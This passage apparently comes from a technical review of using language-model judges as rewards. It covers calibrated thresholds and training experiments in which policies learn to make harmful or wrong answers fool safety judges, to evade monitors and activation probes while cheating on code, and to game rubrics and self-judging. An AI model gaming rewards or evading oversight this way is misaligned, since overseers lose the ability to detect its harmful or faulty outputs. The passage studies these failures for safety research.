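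Each of the two stages has its own threshold, set with labelled cases. On these cases, a judge using a given pair of thresholds would give $m$ verdicts, $w$ of them wrong. The pair is acceptable at a target error rate $\alpha$ if a judge with a true error rate of $\alpha$ would make $w$ or fewer errors in $m$ verdicts no more than 5% of the time. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934). With 100 verdicts and a target of 10%, at most 4 errors are acceptable, because a judge with a 10% error rate would make 4 or fewer errors 2.4% of the time and 5 or fewer 5.8% of the time. The method picks the acceptable pair with the fewest abstentions.

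The table shows the share of cases decided when Qwen3 14B judged answers by Qwen3 8B on four sets of questions.

| Target error rate | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0% | 19% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 5% | 89% | 26% |
| 20% | 100% | 81% | 100% | 86% |

The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. A weak judge can have the same guarantee as a strong one because it abstains more often. With Qwen3 8B as the judge and a 20% target error rate, searching the web raised the share of Natural Questions items that the judge decided from 7% to 82%.

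The guarantee strictly holds only for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches through many pairs on the same data. Badshah and colleagues also report a cautious version that corrects for this search. The error rate is relative to labels from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference.

More importantly for oversight, the limit on the error rate applies to approvals and rejections together. If a judge correctly rejects 90 answers and wrongly approves 10, its error rate is 10%, yet every answer it approved is wrong. A developer who uses the judge as a filter should set the limit on approvals alone, which requires enough labelled approvals.

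### Why a moving policy breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. To test one way this can fail, Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later on two of the question sets. Many of the results had changed, but the error rates stayed below their targets. But nobody had changed those web pages to fool the judge. Badshah and colleagues state that a change of task, judge or answering model requires new calibration, and training changes the answering model at every step.

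As section 1 described, training can push a policy towards answers with a feature that misleads the judge. Suppose a policy writes 700 correct answers and 300 wrong ones, and the judge approves 490 of the correct answers and the 10 wrong ones that have such a feature. The error rate among approvals is 2%. If training leaves the policy's accuracy unchanged but gives 150 of its wrong answers the feature, the error rate among approvals rises to 23% (150 of 640).

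The same thing can happen without training. If a developer samples many answers to each question and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the chosen answers are more likely than average to contain whatever makes the judge score an answer too high. The developer then has to put the labelled cases through the same selection.

Labelling new cases restores the guarantee, but only for the version of the policy that wrote them. A developer who wants a 1% limit would need about 300 new error-free cases (see section 3) each time the policy had changed much, with labels from a source that the persuasive feature doesn't fool. The method is therefore much better suited to filtering a finished model's output than to providing the reward for training one.

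## Experiments that train a model against a judge's probability

There are reasons to expect trouble from both kinds of reward, as discussed in Section 9. With a threshold, a tiny gain in plausibility near the cutoff can earn the full reward, whereas a reward based on the probability itself rises a little with every gain. Lee and colleagues compared the two directly by training a policy on a safety judge's probability and, separately, on the same probability thresholded at 0.5.

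### The same judge with and without a cut

The judge was Jev, the commercial model from section 5, and the policies were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each run lasted 300 steps, and at every step the policy wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts. In the training pool, 40% of the prompts were requests for something harmful. On these, the graded reward was one minus Jev's probability that the response was harmful, and the binary reward was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On the other prompts, the reward in both versions was one minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal, so the policy couldn't do well by refusing everything.

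Lee and colleagues tested whether training would shift harmful responses to where the judge is confidently wrong. A separate safety model, Qwen3Guard, labelled every response, but its labels did not affect the reward. They counted a response as "passed harm" if Qwen3Guard labelled it unsafe and Jev was at least 93% confident that it was safe. They then compared passed harm, as a share of all responses to harmful prompts, between the first 50 steps and steps 150 to 299. They call a statistically significant rise "escape", because the policy then produces more harm that a confidence gate would never send to a stronger judge.

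The table shows the main runs. The last column is the share of harmful responses that Jev passed with confidence.

| Policy and reward | Harmful responses | Passed harm | Share of harm passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
| Llama, probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% |
| Llama, cut at 0.5, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
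| Llama, cut at 0.5, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% |
| Qwen, probability, run 1 | 13.6% → 4.5% | 1.62% → 1.19% | 12% → 26% |
| Qwen, probability, run 2 | 13.0% → 3.7% | 1.14% → 0.45% | 9% → 12% |

Passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, significantly in seven of them. Of these 11 runs, the table omits three Llama runs with different training settings and four runs, two on each policy, with an extra reward for helpfulness. In nine of the 11, passed harm still became a larger share of the remaining harm, because training removed it more slowly than the harm that Jev could detect. In the second Llama run, passed harm fell by 25% and all other harm by 78%.

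With the binary reward, passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, and both rises were significant. An ordinary safety test wouldn't have revealed the increase. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama's compliance rate fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% after binary training.

Both rewards encourage the policy to make harmful responses look safer, but the cut does worse. To explain this, Lee and colleagues point to the sparse and large signals described in section 9. Another possible reason is that the cut gives the same reward to every response the judge passes. Suppose seven of eight responses are refusals with a reward of 0.99, and the eighth is a confident miss with a reward of 0.94. With the cut, all eight earn 1 and the policy learns nothing. With the probability, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the confident miss a push of −2.65, so training makes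 it much less likely. Exaggerating small differences is harmful when all eight responses are bad, but it would be useful here. This explanation requires Jev to rate its confident misses as slightly riskier than refusals, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

### How far to trust the comparison

The binary arm has one policy and two seeds, and individual runs varied a lot. On HarmBench, the two main Llama runs with the probability reward ended at 4.0% and 15.3%. The second is hardly better than the binary runs' 16.3% and 16.7%, although that run was at 1.3% a hundred steps earlier.

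Lee and colleagues didn't run the binary reward on Qwen. The closest substitutes used yes/no verdicts from GPT-4o mini, either for every response to a harmful prompt or only where Jev was unsure. Under these verdicts, passed harm rose in all four Llama runs and fell in all four Qwen runs, but none of the eight changes was significant. The escape under binary rewards may therefore be specific to Llama.

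Much of the binary effect also came from medical and mental-health prompts, which made up about a tenth of the harmful ones. Passed harm on these prompts rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two binary runs. On the other harmful prompts it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, which could be chance. The researchers chose this split after seeing the results. With gpt-oss-120b as a second reference model, passed harm also rose overall in both binary runs, but it did not change significantly on the health prompts.

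The percentages in the table are probably several times too high. Two people labelled 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. Of the 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final human labels. If a similar ratio held for the binary runs, the rise of about 1.6 points would shrink to about 0.2 points. But nobody labelled responses from the binary runs, so the ratio there could be quite different.

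Some of the improvement in safety also came with worse answers to harmless requests. Under the probability reward, Llama's average answer in a test of general helpfulness shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other. An AI judge preferred the new answers to the original model's 23% and 34% of the time. The binary runs lost about as much, so the form of the reward probably isn't the cause. The reward gave credit for not refusing, regardless of how good the answer was. Adding a term for helpfulness raised the judge's preference rate to 59% and 53% on Llama, and Llama's HarmBench rates ended at 1.7% and 3.3%.

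### Blind spots that judges share

A second judge can miss many of the same harmful responses as the first. Lee and colleagues tested two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed in the test described in section 9. With gates that sent the same share of responses to a stronger judge, the classifiers confidently passed 15 and 16 of the 30, compared with about 3 if their errors had been independent of Jev's. Stronger judges did little better on the 10 confident misses from the end of training (section 9), and GPT-4o mini caught none of them. A new version of Jev still confidently passed 29 harmful responses from the same test set.

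Shared blind spots can also mislead the people measuring harm. When WildGuard's probability replaced Jev's as Llama's reward, Qwen3Guard's labels showed almost no change in passed harm. But gpt-oss's labels showed a rise in both runs, which was significant in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses that accounted for the rise began with a refusal and then complied. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

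This is evidence that a policy can escape under a graded reward too, but it comes from one seed and one of two reference models, and no person checked the responses. It also means that the choice of reference model matters for the main result. That result holds up fairly well, since passed harm, as measured with gpt-oss, fell in 10 of the 11 runs that used Jev's probability.

A model trained against one judge can learn to evade other judges too. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on, and penalized it when a judge detected cheating. In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the model learned to make its cheating look innocent. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers.

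### A probability calibrated before training

Wang's study shows that a probability can fail badly as a reward. It used only graded rewards, so we can't tell from it whether a threshold would have worked better.

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained to solve school-level word problems. The judge read a problem and a proposed solution, without the right answer, and immediately answered "Yes" or "No". Before training, Wang fitted the logistic correction from section 3 to the judge's log-odds of "Yes", using the policies' own labelled answers to 1,000 problems. The reward was the corrected probability, and the judge and the correction stayed fixed during training.

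Wang tracked the judge's errors by setting a threshold that 80% of right answers passed before training, then counting how many wrong answers passed it later. The reward did not use this threshold. The table shows eight of the twelve combinations of judge and policy. "Late" means steps 101 to 150, and accuracy is measured on 200 problems held back from training.

| Judge | Policy | AUC before | Wrong answers accepted, before → late | Accuracy, before → step 150 |
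|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

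Across all twelve combinations, the judges ended up accepting between 47% and 99% of wrong answers. The largest average gain in accuracy at any point in training was 3.7 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error on 200 problems. In several combinations, accuracy fell substantially.

Wang then repeated the training with true labels as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward had held it back. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges may not be why it had failed to improve. But it scored 32% after training with true labels, so the weakest Qwen judge clearly caused its drop to 9%.

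Accuracy during training was misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. With the 3B judge, for example, the smaller policy went from 24% to 39%. But in the four such combinations that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policy giving its most likely answer more consistently, and the policy had hardly learned to solve new problems.

Wang examined 220 of the answers that fooled the judges. Most were fluent solutions with a wrong setup, an arithmetic slip or a misread number. Five were correct answers that the automatic marking had misread. In a larger sample for the 7B judge and the larger policy, 12 of 50 accepted "wrong" answers had been mismarked in the same way, so the 54% in the last row is somewhat too high.

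Judges with a higher AUC before training tended to be fooled less. Over the twelve combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and how badly the judge was fooled was −0.69. But AUC didn't explain all of the difference between judges. The Llama and OLMo judges in the table had almost the same AUC and were similar in size, yet they ended up accepting 76% and 89% of wrong answers, respectively.

Lee and colleagues got much better results from a graded reward, probably in part because the tasks were different. A policy that receives a harmful request can always refuse, which is easy and earns nearly the full reward without deceiving the judge. A small model can't always solve a hard problem, but it can learn to write a wrong solution that looks right.

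Another difference is that Lee and colleagues penalised the policy for moving away from the original model, and Wang didn't. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure on the same kind of word problems with a judge that gave marks from 1 to 5, even though the judge was given the right answer. Without such a penalty, the marks rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, because the policy had learned to add meaningless formatting that raised the judge's marks. Adding the penalty prevented the worst of this.

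### Why the calibration did not last

Let $a$ be the share of a policy's answers that are right, and let $f(s)$ and $g(s)$ be how often right and wrong answers get the judge's raw score $s$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score $s$ is right are

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{f(s)}{g(s)}.$$

A correction fitted before training estimates this expression for the original policy. Training then rewards high scores, so wrong answers that score high become more common. That raises $g(s)$ at the top of the scale and lowers the true odds there, but the fixed correction still gives the old odds.

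Wang reports that before training, the 3B judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's held-out answers, and 33% of all the answers were right. So at most 58% of the accepted answers were right (33/57). By step 150, the judge accepted 91%, but only 25% of all the answers were right, so at most 27% of the accepted ones were. With the 1.5B judge, this upper limit fell from 49% to 9%.

Refitting the correction on fresh answers would repair the probabilities but not the ranking. If right and wrong answers all end up with the same high score, the best correction gives every answer the same probability, as the constant judge in section 1 does. The policy then has nothing to learn from. New labels won't fix this, so the developer needs a better judge.

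A judge's low error rate before training doesn't help much if its errors have a pattern. Wong and colleagues built artificial judges by flipping true labels at random until they were 90% or 70% accurate. These prevented cheating as well as or better than real judges that were at least as accurate before training. A policy can learn which features make a real judge go wrong, whereas random errors have no pattern to exploit. The real judges also performed about equally well before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it.

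Calibration can disappear even faster when a model judges its own answers. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow instructions and to judge whether it had followed them, so it could raise its reward by judging more leniently. Its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. Training the model's judging on labelled examples, with a penalty for approving everything, reduced the problem. The researchers argue that a judge needs to be calibrated on what the current policy writes, and that good results on a fixed test set aren't enough.

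### Yes/no criteria added into a score

Many developers give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions the main side effects", and add up its yes/no verdicts into a graded score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models checked the verdicts but did not influence training.

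Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical test, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the score of the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

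The most common error, which made up a third of all cases, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. A probability might reflect doubt that a "yes" leaves out, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't try graded verdicts. They also did only one training run for each setting.

Even with a strong judge, the results on medical questions depended on whether the panel used the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when it judged overall quality without one. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. The policy therefore wrote longer answers with more false claims. A calibrated probability for each criterion wouldn't fix this, because it wouldn't add the criteria the rubrics lacked.

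Yes/no criteria can also hide a change from people monitoring the training. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) gives the example of a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 on which only a 1 passes. A policy whose answers move from 0 to 0.5 produces the same verdicts as before.

### When partial credit misleads

Dash and colleagues worked out when a checklist is a better training signal than a single yes/no verdict on the whole answer. Suppose an answer should get a reward of 1 if it meets all ten requirements and 0 otherwise. One judge gives a single verdict. Another checks each requirement separately and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The reward from the second judge is the share of requirements it approves.

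An answer that meets nine of the ten requirements should get a reward of 0, but its average checklist reward is 0.82. The average squared error is $0.82^2$ plus a small variance, or about 0.68. For the single verdict, the average squared error is the fraction of such answers that the judge wrongly passes. The checklist is therefore closer to the ideal reward only if the single judge would pass more than 68% of these answers. For an answer that meets two of the ten requirements, the threshold is 8%.

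A checklist mainly helps with answers that are far from good enough, and it rewards nearly good enough answers too much. This can still be worthwhile in practice, because a policy that gets no reward until everything is right may never start to improve. Training on checklists raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points.

Partial credit works less well when one requirement matters much more than the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes policies that miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if the policy meets every criterion in a group, but this brings back an all-or-nothing verdict.

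The best evidence for a yes/no verdict comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), in which Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to make fewer false claims. The binary reward was 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between the answer and a set of web documents, and 0 otherwise. The graded reward was the share of the answer's claims that the documents supported. After binary training, 45.8% of the claims in long answers were false, compared with 51.7% after graded training. General answer quality, measured by AlpacaEval, fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and by 22.8% with the graded one. The model trained on the binary reward made nearly as many true claims as before, so it hadn't improved just by writing less.

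Chen and colleagues think the graded reward encouraged stylistic changes that made answers look better supported. But the two rewards also checked different things: the binary one checked the whole answer for contradictions, while the graded one extracted claims and looked for support. The graded reward also wasn't a judge's probability. They didn't test rewarding a judge's probability that the whole answer is free of errors, which would be graded but wouldn't give credit for the true sentences in a partly false answer.

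### Graded penalties

Wong and colleagues compared graded and binary penalties for cheating. They made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score, applied a fixed penalty above a threshold, or dropped the flagged answers from training. They also varied the penalty's weight and the threshold, and ran ten seeds for each setting. The monitors were either AI judges or probes that read the policy's activations.

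The stronger the penalty signal was relative to the rest of the reward, the fewer runs ended in cheating or collapse (a correlation of −0.65). A proportional penalty gave the strongest signal, and dropping flagged answers gave the weakest. But with probes, stronger signals also correlated with more evasion, in which the policy changed its activations so that the probe no longer detected the cheating. This correlation was weaker, with a magnitude of 0.24. When a proportional penalty had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers stopped the policy from changing its activations, but it still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start.

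These results are hard to compare with those of Lee and colleagues. A proportional penalty applies to every answer with a score above zero, while a thresholded one applies only to flagged answers, so switching between them changes the total penalty as well as its form. In the safety experiment, the judge's probability was the whole reward on harmful prompts in both arms. The programming task had a separate reward for correct code, and the monitor's share of the total reward seems to have mattered at least as much as whether its signal was graded or thresholded.
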